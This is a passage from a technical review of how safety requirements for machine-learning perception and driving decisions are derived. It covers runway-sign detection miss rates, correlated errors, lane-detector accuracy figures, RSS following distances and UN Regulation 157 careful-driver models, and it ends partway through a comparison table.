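The number of images depends on the time available to detect a sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s) and has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. It covers 46 metres while the pilot takes three seconds to react, and another 20 metres while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The component examines 12 images per sign, which implies about ten per second.

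The component confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It overlooks the sign if the model misses it in 7 or more. If each image has the same miss probability p and the misses are independent, then

P(sign overlooked) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the others bring the sum to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. That is a quarter of the limit. At p = 0.124 the sum just reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴.

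Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 on the test images (a recall of at least 0.9) and a true miss rate in operation of at most 0.124. The gap between these two miss-rate limits allows for sampling error and determines how many test images Pai requires.

The confirmation threshold matters as much as the model. The table gives the result of the same formula for three thresholds.

| Detections needed, out of 12 | Misses that lose the sign | Highest permitted miss rate per image | Lowest permitted recall |
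|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.124 | 0.876 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.083 | 0.917 |

A lower threshold allows a less accurate model but produces more false warnings. Suppose the model falsely detects a sign in one image out of ten, independently for each image. About 5 in 10,000 sequences without a sign would then produce a warning with a threshold of 6, and about 43 would with a threshold of 5. Pai leaves false detections for later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

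Dmitriev and colleagues chose a threshold of 5 and a miss rate of up to 0.19 using a Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial well only when misses are rare. Pai finds the justification for these values weak. The binomial formula supports this criticism, because with the same values it gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is twice the limit. Pai also corrects the earlier study's fault tree, which equated a missing warning with loss of the warning function, even though a warning can fail to appear while all the equipment is working.

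One of Pai's own requirements is hard to apply. It limits the share of missed images in a sequence to 0.187 (the mean of the binomial distribution plus one standard deviation), or about two in twelve. A model with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed this limit in 11% of sequences, although nearly all of those sequences would still end in a correct warning.

### When misses repeat

Most of the safety in this calculation comes from assuming that the seven misses are independent, so that their probabilities multiply. A limit 100 times stricter, as for a major failure condition, would raise the lowest permitted recall only from 0.876 to 0.94. A limit a million times stricter, as for a catastrophic one, would raise it to 0.984. A camera that met this last requirement could still miss about one sign in sixty per image, and few engineers would trust an aircraft to it.

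As with the unusual cars in the stopped-car study by Salay and colleagues, a model that misses a faded sign in one image will probably miss it in the next. A few such signs are enough to use up the limit, as a calculation that Pai does not make can show. Suppose that misses are independent for most signs, but that for a share c of them all 12 images give the same result. The miss probability per image is still 0.1 for every sign. A sign in the second group is then overlooked with probability 0.1, and the overall probability is

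P(sign overlooked) = (1 − c) × 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ + c × 0.1.

This reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ at c = 0.0015, or 0.15% of signs.

| Share of signs on which misses repeat | Probability of overlooking a sign | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | a quarter |
| 0.15% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | equal |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 5 times |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 50 times |
| 100% | 0.1 | 500 times |

Recall measured on single images drawn at random would be 0.9 in every row of the table, so it cannot be used to tell the rows apart. If nothing is known about how misses repeat, only a recall of at least 0.9998 is certain to meet the limit.

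*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a similar result in simulations of a car following another vehicle. More frequent detection of the vehicle ahead led to fewer collisions, but the length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. With short enough gaps, the car could avoid a collision even when its detection rate was low.

Pai acknowledges that the misses are not independent, because the images form a correlated series and a model without memory gives similar answers to similar images. Pai argues that the binomial formula serves only to set the requirements, which meet the limit "by construction". To verify the requirements, engineers must use realistic sequences and may not assume independence. Pai also places a model with random errors between one that is always right and one that is always wrong, and concludes that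 requirements based on random errors describe the worst tolerable case.

The part about verification is sound because Pai's first requirement, which limits overlooked signs to one in 5,000, does not assume that misses are independent. Engineers who test the whole component on real approaches to signs will count every sign it overlooks, including those where misses repeat.

The claim about construction holds only if misses are independent. A model whose misses repeat is also neither always right nor always wrong, but it can have a recall of 0.9 and still exceed the limit many times over. Independence is close to the best case, so a model with a recall well below 0.876 has little chance of meeting the limit. The recall requirement is therefore useful for rejecting models, and a model that reaches 0.9 is worth testing on whole sequences.

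Engineers can narrow the gap by separating the causes of misses. Salay and colleagues describe a car that misjudges an oncoming car's position while waiting to turn left. If rain or snow disturbs the sensor, they consider it reasonable to treat the errors in successive frames as independent. If the oncoming car's reflective surface causes the error, the error will recur in every frame. They propose a different formula for each condition, and a separate one for unusual cars. For runway signs, this would mean estimating what share of signs are faded, dirty or partly hidden, and assuming that repeated images of those signs do not reduce the chance of a miss.

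### From 10⁻⁸ per hour to the accuracy of a lane detector

The York derivation starts at the level of the whole vehicle. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) considers a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane on a US highway. A model finds the lane markings in each camera image, a tracker calculates how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 31 m/s (about 112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 metres wide.

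| Level | Requirement | Limit on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car stays within the safe drivable area | 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The error in the car's lateral position does not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive frames | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | The tracker does not extrapolate from old detections for more than 0.94 s | None stated |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889 | |
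| Model | Recall above 0.910 | |
| Model | Precision above 0.995 | |
| Model | Mean squared error of correct detections below "0.66 m" | |

Accuracy here is the share of all answers that are right, including correct reports that there is no marking. A centred car has 0.95 metres of free lane on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres would leave it 0.29 metres from the line.

Between the perception and model levels, Shahbeigi and colleagues place requirements for the ML component. An ordinary requirement might state only that the detector must pass the positions of any visible markings on to the tracker. This leaves open how often the detector may be wrong and by how much. They therefore propose a template with these parts, in order:

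[context] [condition] [metric] SHALL [relation] [acceptance criterion] [number of inputs] [probability of failure] [confidence]

With illustrative values filled in, the requirement could read: "On a dry highway by day, when lane markings are visible, the lateral error of the detected markings shall be at most 0.66 m, over any 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, at 90% confidence." The number of inputs, here 143 frames, is the most useful addition, because bad frames endanger a lane-keeping car only when they occur in a long run. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the confidence element and the full derivations to a later paper.

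### Recalculating the York figures

To allow for errors that persist from frame to frame, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that the failure rate grows by a factor of 1.05 per frame. They require the cumulative probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They report that the initial failure rate must then be below 0.027, which means the accuracy must be at least 0.973.

The bound of 0.027 does not follow from the description. Growth by a factor of 1.05 per frame over 143 frames multiplies the initial rate by 1.05¹⁴³, or about 1,070. The initial rate would therefore have to be below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 1,070, or about 6 × 10⁻¹³, and no camera model comes close to that.

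A different calculation does reproduce the published figure, although the paper does not state it. If p is the probability of an error in the first frame, and each further error is 1.05 times as likely as the one before, then the probability of 143 errors in a row is

p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p.

Setting this equal to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives a permitted error rate of p = 0.027. But the factors are probabilities, and from the 76th frame on they exceed 1, reaching about 28 at the last frame. Capping them at 1 raises the permitted error rate to 0.24. The table compares these readings with the two extreme cases.

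| Relation between errors in successive frames | Permitted error rate per frame | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Each 1.05 times as likely as the last, up to a probability of 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| The same, without the upper limit | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| All 143 frames fail together | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.9999999994 |
| Initial rate multiplied by 1.05¹⁴³ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | Even higher |

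A lane detector that is wrong in 86% of frames would pass if its errors were independent, but no detector would pass if errors always persisted. The factor of 1.05 determines where the requirement falls between these extremes, and it is an assumption that no measurement supports.

Shahbeigi and colleagues then relax the required accuracy from 0.973 to 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. They say they balanced the derived figure against safeguards elsewhere in the system and the results of offline validation, but they give no calculation. An accuracy of 0.889 would be strict enough if the factors stop at 1, but it is too lax under their own bound.

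The recall and precision figures come from two constraints. Wrong frames may make up at most 0.027 of the total, and frames in which the model reports no marking may make up at most 0.798. The second limit is evidently the solution of x⁹⁴ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, where 94 is the number of frames in the permitted 0.94 seconds of extrapolation. This calculation treats frames without a detection as independent, but the first constraint assumes that one error makes others more likely. The two constraints alone would allow a recall as low as 0.88 and a precision as low as 0.87, so the published recall of 0.910 and precision of 0.995 must also depend on something else.

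The accuracy requirement of 0.889 is also redundant, because any model with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 has an accuracy of at least 0.906. If every frame contains a marking, as is nearly always the case on a highway, such a model may be wrong in 9.4% of frames, about three and a half times the 0.027 from which the derivation started.

The units also need correcting, because the limit for perception is per hour but the 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to a run of 143 frames. Since 94 frames last 0.94 seconds, the camera takes 100 frames per second, and an hour contains about 2,500 runs of 143 frames. A probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per run would add up to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, roughly 300 times the limit.

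The mean squared error should be in square metres. If the limit is 0.66 m², a typical error may be as large as 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres that the perception requirement allows. Squaring 0.66 metres gives a limit of 0.44 m², but this restricts only the average squared error. A detector that is exact 90% of the time and wrong by two metres the other 10% would have a mean squared error of 0.4 m² and pass.

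The chain of requirements still has value because Shahbeigi and colleagues record where each figure comes from, so a reader can find the step that fails. That is impossible with the unexplained 95% in the stop-sign example. But this derivation does not justify adopting 0.889, 0.910 or 0.995 as a safety requirement.

They also set a rule for errors that are unacceptable however improbable they are. Certain inputs or gaps in the training data can make the model fail every time, and if validation finds any reproducible failure, the safety process must be repeated. Taken literally, this rule conflicts with a recall of 0.910, because a trained model is a fixed function and every miss within the permitted 9% is therefore reproducible. The rule becomes workable if it applies only to failures that last for enough frames to be dangerous.

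### Separate requirements for separate conditions

A model may satisfy its requirements on average but fail in fog. Engineers call a model robust if it keeps performing adequately when conditions vary. Shahbeigi and colleagues address robustness by dividing the ODD into partial operational domains, such as a highway in sunshine and the same highway in rain. Each performance requirement applies to a stated list of partial domains, and together the listed domains must cover every part of the ODD relevant to the model. AMLAS, York's general guidance on assuring machine learning, instead suggests developing performance and robustness requirements separately.

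An experiment with a pedestrian detector shows why the division is worthwhile. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained a widely used type of detector on a large collection of driving images and tested it on 24,650 people. It found 65% of them overall and 65% of those seen by day in clear weather, but 58% on rainy nights and only 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The foggy cases are so rare that leaving them out would change the overall detection rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

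Conditions such as fog also cause some of the repeated misses, because a sign or person hidden by fog in one image will usually be hidden in the next. The assumption that misses are independent is therefore less unrealistic within a single partial domain than across the whole ODD, though unusual objects can still cause repeated misses in any partial domain.

Splitting the data into domains leaves less for each one. Five kinds of weather, three of lighting and four of road make 60 combinations. In the test by Herd and colleagues, a truck appeared in fog at night only once, and the detector missed it. Their method reports this as an estimate with very high uncertainty, so engineers have reason to test more or to exclude foggy nights from the ODD. The method depends on correct labels for the conditions. When the researchers deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, the detector appeared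 to perform better in fog than it did. Shahbeigi and colleagues limit the number of domains by leaving out attributes that don't affect the model, such as air temperature, and recording the omission.

Pai proposes to put robustness into the same budget as ordinary errors. In conventional aircraft software, a program that cannot cope with abnormal inputs has inadequate requirements, and Pai sees no reason to treat a model differently. The permitted miss rate of 0.124 would then cover both kinds:

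0.124 = misses caused by abnormal inputs + misses on ordinary new inputs.

If glare and dirt on the lens accounted for 0.03, ordinary images would have to stay below 0.094. This keeps engineers from reporting a good recall on clean images while ignoring the rest. But a single total again doesn't show whether the misses fall on the same sign. A dirty lens spoils all 12 images of a sign, so these misses use up far more of the component's limit than the same number of scattered ones. Dividing the ODD avoids this problem, and the two proposals would work better together than alone.

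A machine learning component also needs requirements for how it performs when other parts of the vehicle are faulty. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) require a pedestrian detector to perform in all situations within the ODD and also after defined failures such as scratches on the camera lens. They could not check the second requirement because they had neither images from worn cameras nor a validated way to simulate wear. No one can check a robustness requirement like this until someone specifies how many scratches the detector must tolerate.

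### Why recall and precision can mislead

Every missed object lowers recall by the same amount. Shahbeigi and colleagues point out that missing a pedestrian on the pavement may pose a negligible risk, while missing one in the car's path can be catastrophic. In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 pedestrians, 950 on the pavement and 50 in the lane. Detector A misses 40, all on the pavement, and has a recall of 0.96. Detector B misses 20, all in the lane, and has a recall of 0.98. A developer who went by recall would choose B, even though it misses 40% of the pedestrians in the lane.

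Precision also fails to reflect how dangerous an error is. In the lane-centring case, a false marking closer than the real one is more dangerous than one farther away because it can pull the car out of position, but both lower precision by the same amount.

Salay and colleagues replace these general measures with what they call risk-aware metrics. Engineers first define a dangerous situation and the errors that matter in it. They then select test frames that represent this situation, and calculate

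risk-aware error rate = frames with a dangerous error / all selected frames.

In their example of a stopped car ahead, they tested the detector only on frames with a car in front and counted only failures to detect that car, not missed parked cars or cyclists. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same safety-case template to another detector and counts a miss as hazardous only if it falls inside a marked region of the image.

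Each such metric applies to one hazard under one set of conditions, so an engineer can trace it to the limit it came from. The same kind of miss can therefore have several limits. For example, failing to detect a car within 20 metres might be tolerable once in a hundred frames in one situation and once in a thousand in another. Oboril and colleagues observe that a faster car needs a longer safe distance, so misses farther away begin to matter as speed increases.

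These metrics have two drawbacks: the test set for each is much smaller than the whole collection, and their usefulness depends on the analysis used to decide which errors are dangerous. If engineers count only pedestrians in the lane, they ignore a child on the pavement who is about to run into the road. A safer rule would count everyone who could reach the lane before the car has passed. General recall is still worth reporting beside the risk-aware figures, since a model that misses many harmless objects may have a weakness that nobody has yet linked to a hazard.

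The pedestrian-crossing study shows how a general measure can fail to test the requirement it was meant for. Gauerhof and colleagues require that, from 50 metres away, the detector misses a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five and places the person within 50 centimetres of the true position. They derive the 50 metres from a car travelling at 60 km/h that slows by 20 km/h per second when braking. Such a car stops within 25 metres, which leaves another 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds, for reacting.

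Gauerhof and colleagues allow one miss in five because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. But at 30 frames per second, an average of one in five also permits six consecutive misses within a second. A limit on consecutive misses would fit the purpose better. They did not test the one-in-five requirement because they had no processing pipeline to evaluate it with.

They measured the log-average miss rate instead, a common metric that averages the miss rate over a range of false-alarm rates. It was 29% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels, 8% for unobstructed pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels tall, and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Distant people look smaller, and the requirement applies to people 50 metres away, but in most of the recordings the pedestrians were very close to the car. The 29% therefore mixes easy cases with hard ones and gives little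 information about the miss rate at the distance where the car must decide to brake.

Errors can also come from the rule that uses the model's output. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) discusses a robot that stops when a camera shows a person in its way. An earlier laboratory study had reported no missed dangers but false stops in 65% of frames. The stopping rule considered how far to the side a person was but not how far ahead, so the robot stopped even for people who were far away. Because this overcautious rule explains the lack of missed dangers, that result is little evidence of how well the camera worked.

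To separate the two, the paper recommends recalculating the metrics with the person's true position as input. Any remaining errors come from the rule. The paper also recommends counting missed dangers as whole events and stating how many misses occurred because the detector gave no position. For the runway-sign detector, counting whole events would mean reporting overlooked signs alongside missed images, which would have revealed repeated misses immediately.

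### Deriving requirements from simulation

Deciding by hand which errors are dangerous becomes difficult when a scene contains many road users. *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, by Singh, Hari and colleagues from NVIDIA, proposes using simulation instead. The method starts with a driving scenario in which the car is safe if it perceives everything correctly. At each time step, the simulator adds an error to the positions and speeds that the planner receives, the planner reacts to the incorrect data, and the simulated car moves. If the car never comes too close to another object, that sequence of errors is acceptable.

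After many runs, engineers can draw a boundary between acceptable and dangerous errors and translate it into requirements. Examples are a maximum error in the car's estimate of its own position along and across the road, and the distances ahead, behind and to the side within which it must detect every object. The requirements can differ between places. Singh and colleagues expect them to include both high recall and high precision on a highway, where needless braking is dangerous, while high recall may be enough in a pedestrian zone.

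The main obstacle is the number of possible error sequences. In a ten-second scenario with ten steps per second, a single object that the car either sees or misses at each step gives 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁰. Singh and colleagues suggest leaving out physically impossible errors, considering only objects that could collide with the car, and using a simple simulator that computes motion without generating camera images. They also suggest finding the largest tolerable error at each step while all other errors are zero. This is fast but can miss dangerous combinations of errors. For example, a car may cope with either losing sight of an obstacle for half a second or misjudging its distance by two metres, but crash when both happen together.

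The proposal contains no numerical results, so its accuracy is unknown, but a narrower version has worked. In the stopped-car study by Salay and colleagues, the figure of 14 missed frames came partly from simulating interruptions in braking, and it gave the detector a requirement that no general metric could have supplied. The result of any such simulation holds only for the planner and the behaviour of other drivers that were simulated. If developers change the planner to brake later, they must derive the perception requirements again.

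### Requirements based on human sight

Engineers can also use human perception as the standard for what a model should recognise. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), by Hu, Marsso and colleagues, takes this approach. According to Pai's summary, the method uses safety-relevant changes to an image that do not affect human performance, and requires the model to handle them too. For example, if people still recognise a pedestrian after software adds a certain amount of fog to a photograph, the model must also recognise the pedestrian.

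Using human performance as the reference gives a reason for where to set the limit, which partial domains lack. "Sufficient performance in fog" is vague, but researchers can measure the fog density at which people begin to make mistakes. They also don't need a written definition of a pedestrian, because they compare the model's answer with a person's.

The method does not start from a tolerable rate of harm, an objection that Singh and colleagues make to an earlier paper from the same line of research. That paper takes human performance as its benchmark instead of breaking down the vehicle's requirements. A model could match human sight in every test and still miss more signs than a fault tree allows, or it could fall short of human sight only for distant objects that the car does not need to see. Human drivers also hit pedestrians at night partly because they cannot see them, so a developer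 whose car has lidar should require the car to detect people on a dark road whom a driver would miss.

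## Requirements for learned decisions: braking, steering and collision avoidance

Engineers can check a pedestrian detector against photographs in which a person has already marked the pedestrians, but driving decisions have no comparable set of correct answers. A car that comes up behind a slow truck may brake or change lanes, and both can be safe. A recording of a human driver shows one acceptable choice, so a model that chooses differently has not necessarily made an error. Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components*, observe that testable requirements are hard to write when engineers seldom know the outcome in advance.

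The quality of a decision also depends on what other people do next. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that developers can validate sensing, but not planning, on recorded data. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the driver behind will react differently, and the recording does not contain that reaction.

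Simulation helps only in part. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the car supplier Mobileye imagine a simulator that predicts one planner's accident rate almost perfectly. Engineers then change the planner, and the new version has a 10⁻⁸ probability of making an odd move that confuses human drivers. The simulator may not model that confusion, and its accuracy with the old planner would not reveal the gap.

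Engineers can instead limit the states the vehicle may enter. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write this requirement for an emergency braking system as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is the set of known safe states. If the car starts in any state in S, the system's actions must keep it in S. Any braking pattern that does this is acceptable, so there doesn't need to be a single right answer. Engineers still have to specify which states belong to S.

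### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, defines safe states mainly through distances. It turns five rules of careful driving into formulas, starting with the rule against hitting the car in front. RSS is designed so that the car never causes a collision, provided that others behave within reasonable limits. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop others from driving into it.

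For the following distance, the worst case is that the leader brakes as hard as the model allows while the car behind is still accelerating. The calculation has three parts:

- During the response time ρ, the rear car accelerates at a. It covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches the speed v_r + a·ρ.
- It then brakes at b_rear, the least braking that it guarantees, and covers (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_rear) before it stops.
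- The leader brakes at b_lead, the hardest braking that the model assumes, and stops after v_f² / (2·b_lead).

The gap must make up the difference, so the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_rear) − v_f² / (2·b_lead),

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at no less than 4 m/s². The leader brakes at up to 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres while responding and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs up to 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 metres to stop, while the leader needs at least 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43.2 metres.

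If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions uses induction. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and at the moment the gap becomes unsafe, the remaining distance is just enough for the required braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for driving in a line, and carries the proof over to executable code.

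Many emergency braking systems use a simpler limit, the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2019) shows why this is a poor requirement for following another car. A car at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s closes the gap by a centimetre per second, so a system that acts at two seconds to collision would let the gap shrink to two centimetres.

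### How much the assumptions matter

The formula is exact, but its result depends heavily on the assumed braking. The table uses the same speeds, response time and acceleration as the example.

| Rear car's guaranteed braking, m/s² | Leader's hardest braking, m/s² | Safe distance, m |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 14.3 |
| 6 | 8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 34.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 43.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 48.2 |
| 4 | Stops instantly | 68.2 |
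| 2 | 8 | 100.9 |

Doubling the response time to one second increases the distance from 43.2 to 62.6 metres. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) covers systems that run driving functions outside the vehicle, where any network delay adds to the response time and therefore to the distance.

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated following distances at 25 m/s for a wide range of braking values. The distances run from 1.4 metres, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with very poor grip, to 727 metres, for a car on ice behind one that can stop almost at once. No single distance in that range would be a usable requirement for all roads.

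Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because these values determine what every driver may assume about others. The engineering association IEEE (2022) took a step towards this with its standard IEEE 2846, which lists the minimum assumptions a safety model must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users in a set of traffic scenarios, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake. According to the IEEE working group, a companion document from 2024 gives guidance on finding values or ranges for these assumptions. A developer who follows the standard must therefore consider the braking of the vehicle ahead, but still has to justify the value chosen for it, such as 8 m/s² instead of 6 m/s².

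UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's help, originally set a minimum gap based only on speed. The text on the legal website Lexploria gives 26.7 metres at 60 km/h, while the RSS formula with the example's values gives 32.6 metres. The formula also gives 26.7 metres if the rear car is assumed to brake at no less than about 4.7 m/s², so the regulation's fixed table contains an unstated braking assumption too.

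Analysts who cannot justify a single value can check whether their conclusion holds across a range of values. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) tests all 27 combinations of three response times, three braking rates for the lead vehicle and three for the following vehicle, and reports no conclusion that depends on a single choice.

### Is the distance too cautious?

The most common complaint about RSS is that it makes cars drive too cautiously. *ScenePilot* (2026) attributes the excess distance to the assumptions that the car may accelerate during the response time and then brakes only gently. In the example, a car that holds its speed for half a second and then brakes as hard as the car ahead needs only 10 metres. If it leaves 43 metres on a busy road, other drivers will move into the gap, and each one creates a new unsafe distance.

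A defender can answer that RSS is already much less cautious than it could be. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a car which allowed for every possible car in front would always have to keep the distance needed behind a race car. The RSS values are meant to cover reasonable behaviour, so the proof no longer applies when the car in front brakes harder than assumed. The frequency of such braking should be measured and included in the risk budget of the whole vehicle.

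Developers can also reduce the distance where conditions are good. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many small "micro-ODDs", such as a flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and using the worst braking values within each one. The proof then holds as long as the car has chosen the right micro-ODD, so the uncertainty is now about that choice. In freezing weather, the car could switch to a more cautious micro-ODD before it reaches a bridge, even if it has not detected any ice.

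*VLM-CASE* (2026) adjusts the values continuously. A model that interprets images reports the road surface, and the formula limits the car's own braking to what the reported friction allows. With the example's other values unchanged, the formula gives a distance of about 15 metres for a friction coefficient of 0.8 and 64 metres for 0.3. Poor visibility adds a further margin. This method allows a shorter distance on dry roads, but if the model mistakes ice for wet asphalt, the calculated distance is far too short, so the friction estimate needs its own safety requirement.

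*SafeCast* (2025) forecasts the movements of other road users and estimates their acceleration and braking limits from their past movements. This is meant to reduce excessive caution. Basing a safety requirement on these estimates is risky, because a driver who has braked gently for ten minutes can still brake at 8 m/s² when a child runs into the road.

### What the proof leaves out

The RSS formula assumes that the positions and speeds of other cars are known. If perception measures the leader's speed as 22 m/s when it is 20, the calculated distance in the example shrinks from 43.2 to 37.9 metres. If perception misses the leader, the car keeps no distance from it. IEEE 2846 excludes perception and prediction errors from its scope and states that it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

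Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that proof can cover the decisions, while redundant sensing and offline tests cover perception. They aim for 10⁻⁹ fatalities per hour with only about 10⁵ hours of recorded driving, which works if the sensing systems fail independently. As the earlier fault-tree example showed, a small share of failures common to those systems can invalidate such a calculation. *Vision Zero* concedes that one failure per 100 dangerous situations would be far too many for an autonomous car, though it might be acceptable in a system that assists a human driver.

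Koopman and colleagues found that the formula can miss a collision that happens before the two cars come to rest, because it compares only where they stop. Suppose that the rear car in the example brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at only 4. The formula then gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car stops well behind the leader. But the rear car is still accelerating when the leader starts to brake, and it closes in by 2.4 metres before its stronger brakes take effect. The original proof is valid because it assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes, but a programmer who used the formula outside that case would make an error. Koopman and colleagues add a term to cover cases where the rear car has the stronger brakes.

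Even with a complete proof, developers must therefore meet a numerical limit on how often its assumptions are false. They can derive this limit from the vehicle's risk budget, just as they would a limit on missed objects.

### Traffic rules with thresholds

A safe distance covers only a small part of what the law expects of a driver. Researchers have translated other traffic rules into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a given time. A well-known example is the work of Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, who formalised rules for German motorways in 2020. A rule of this kind might be:

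always (another car cuts in → within 3 s, gap ≥ safe distance)

The time allowance matters because a cut-in can make the gap unsafe through no fault of the car behind. Suppose a car cuts in 30 metres ahead, with both cars at 20 m/s and the RSS values used above. If the rear car brakes at 1 m/s², the gap grows and the required distance shrinks until both are 32 metres, after about two seconds. Braking at 2 m/s² restores the safe distance in about 1.1 seconds. Both satisfy the rule, but braking at 0.5 m/s² does not, so the rule limits the decision while allowing more than one answer.

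Traffic laws rarely give numeric thresholds. A road code may forbid hard braking without a compelling reason, but someone has to decide which deceleration counts as hard and which reasons are compelling. Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 m/s² can reclassify the same braking from a violation to lawful driving. These thresholds are safety assumptions, like the braking values in RSS, and need the same justification.

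Some rules also define what a driver may do. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) rewrites RSS in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Under its rules, a car must avoid aggressive driving but may drive assertively. The paper does not cover general traffic law.

Driving rules can conflict, as when a delivery van blocks the lane and the only way past it crosses a solid line. In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed "rulebooks" for such cases. Each rule has a numerical measure of how badly a planned path violates it, and the rules have an order of priority. The planner compares paths on the most important rule first and considers a lower rule only if the paths are tied on all the rules above it.

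Ranking rules by priority can have unintended effects. Suppose a car's priorities are, in order, to avoid collisions, not to cross solid lines, and to make progress. If a van blocks the lane and the car would have to cross a solid line to pass it, the car will wait for as long as the van stays there, because waiting violates only the lowest rule. Engineers can fix this by ranking a rule with a time limit, such as "do not block the road for more than 30 seconds", above the rule on solid lines. Engineers should therefore test the ranking on concrete cases, even if every rule in it looks sensible.

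### Comparison with a careful driver

Regulators often prefer to judge an automated car by whether a good human driver could have avoided the crash. An annex to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* describes two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver. If a model avoids a collision in a simulated scenario, the scenario counts as preventable and the automated car must avoid the collision too. The scenarios are a car cutting in, a car ahead leaving the lane and revealing an obstacle, and a car ahead braking suddenly.

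The first model detects a cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It allows 0.4 seconds for assessing the risk and 0.75 seconds for starting to brake, then increases braking to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) over 0.6 seconds. It brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds.

These values determine which cut-ins are preventable. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car at a steady 40 km/h moves into its lane. The gap closes at 5.6 m/s, shrinking by 6.4 metres in the 1.15 seconds before the model brakes and by another 3.6 metres before the speeds match. The collision is therefore preventable if the gap was at least 10 metres when the other car left the centre of its lane. With a gap of 8 metres, the model would crash, so the automated car would be allowed to crash too.

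The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes earlier and more gently than the first. It calculates one distance that would be safe with comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and a shorter one that would require maximum braking of 6 m/s². When the gap is between these distances, it brakes in proportion to the danger. If the automated car is driving at 20 m/s and a car at 15 m/s starts to cut in 45 metres ahead, this model soon brakes at about 1.7 m/s², while the first model doesn't brake until the gap is down to 10 metres.

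Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with real drivers. They took 38 near-crashes from a large US study in which volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. In each, another car had cut in and the driver had braked just in time. They reconstructed each event and replaced the driver's braking with each model's response.

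| | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
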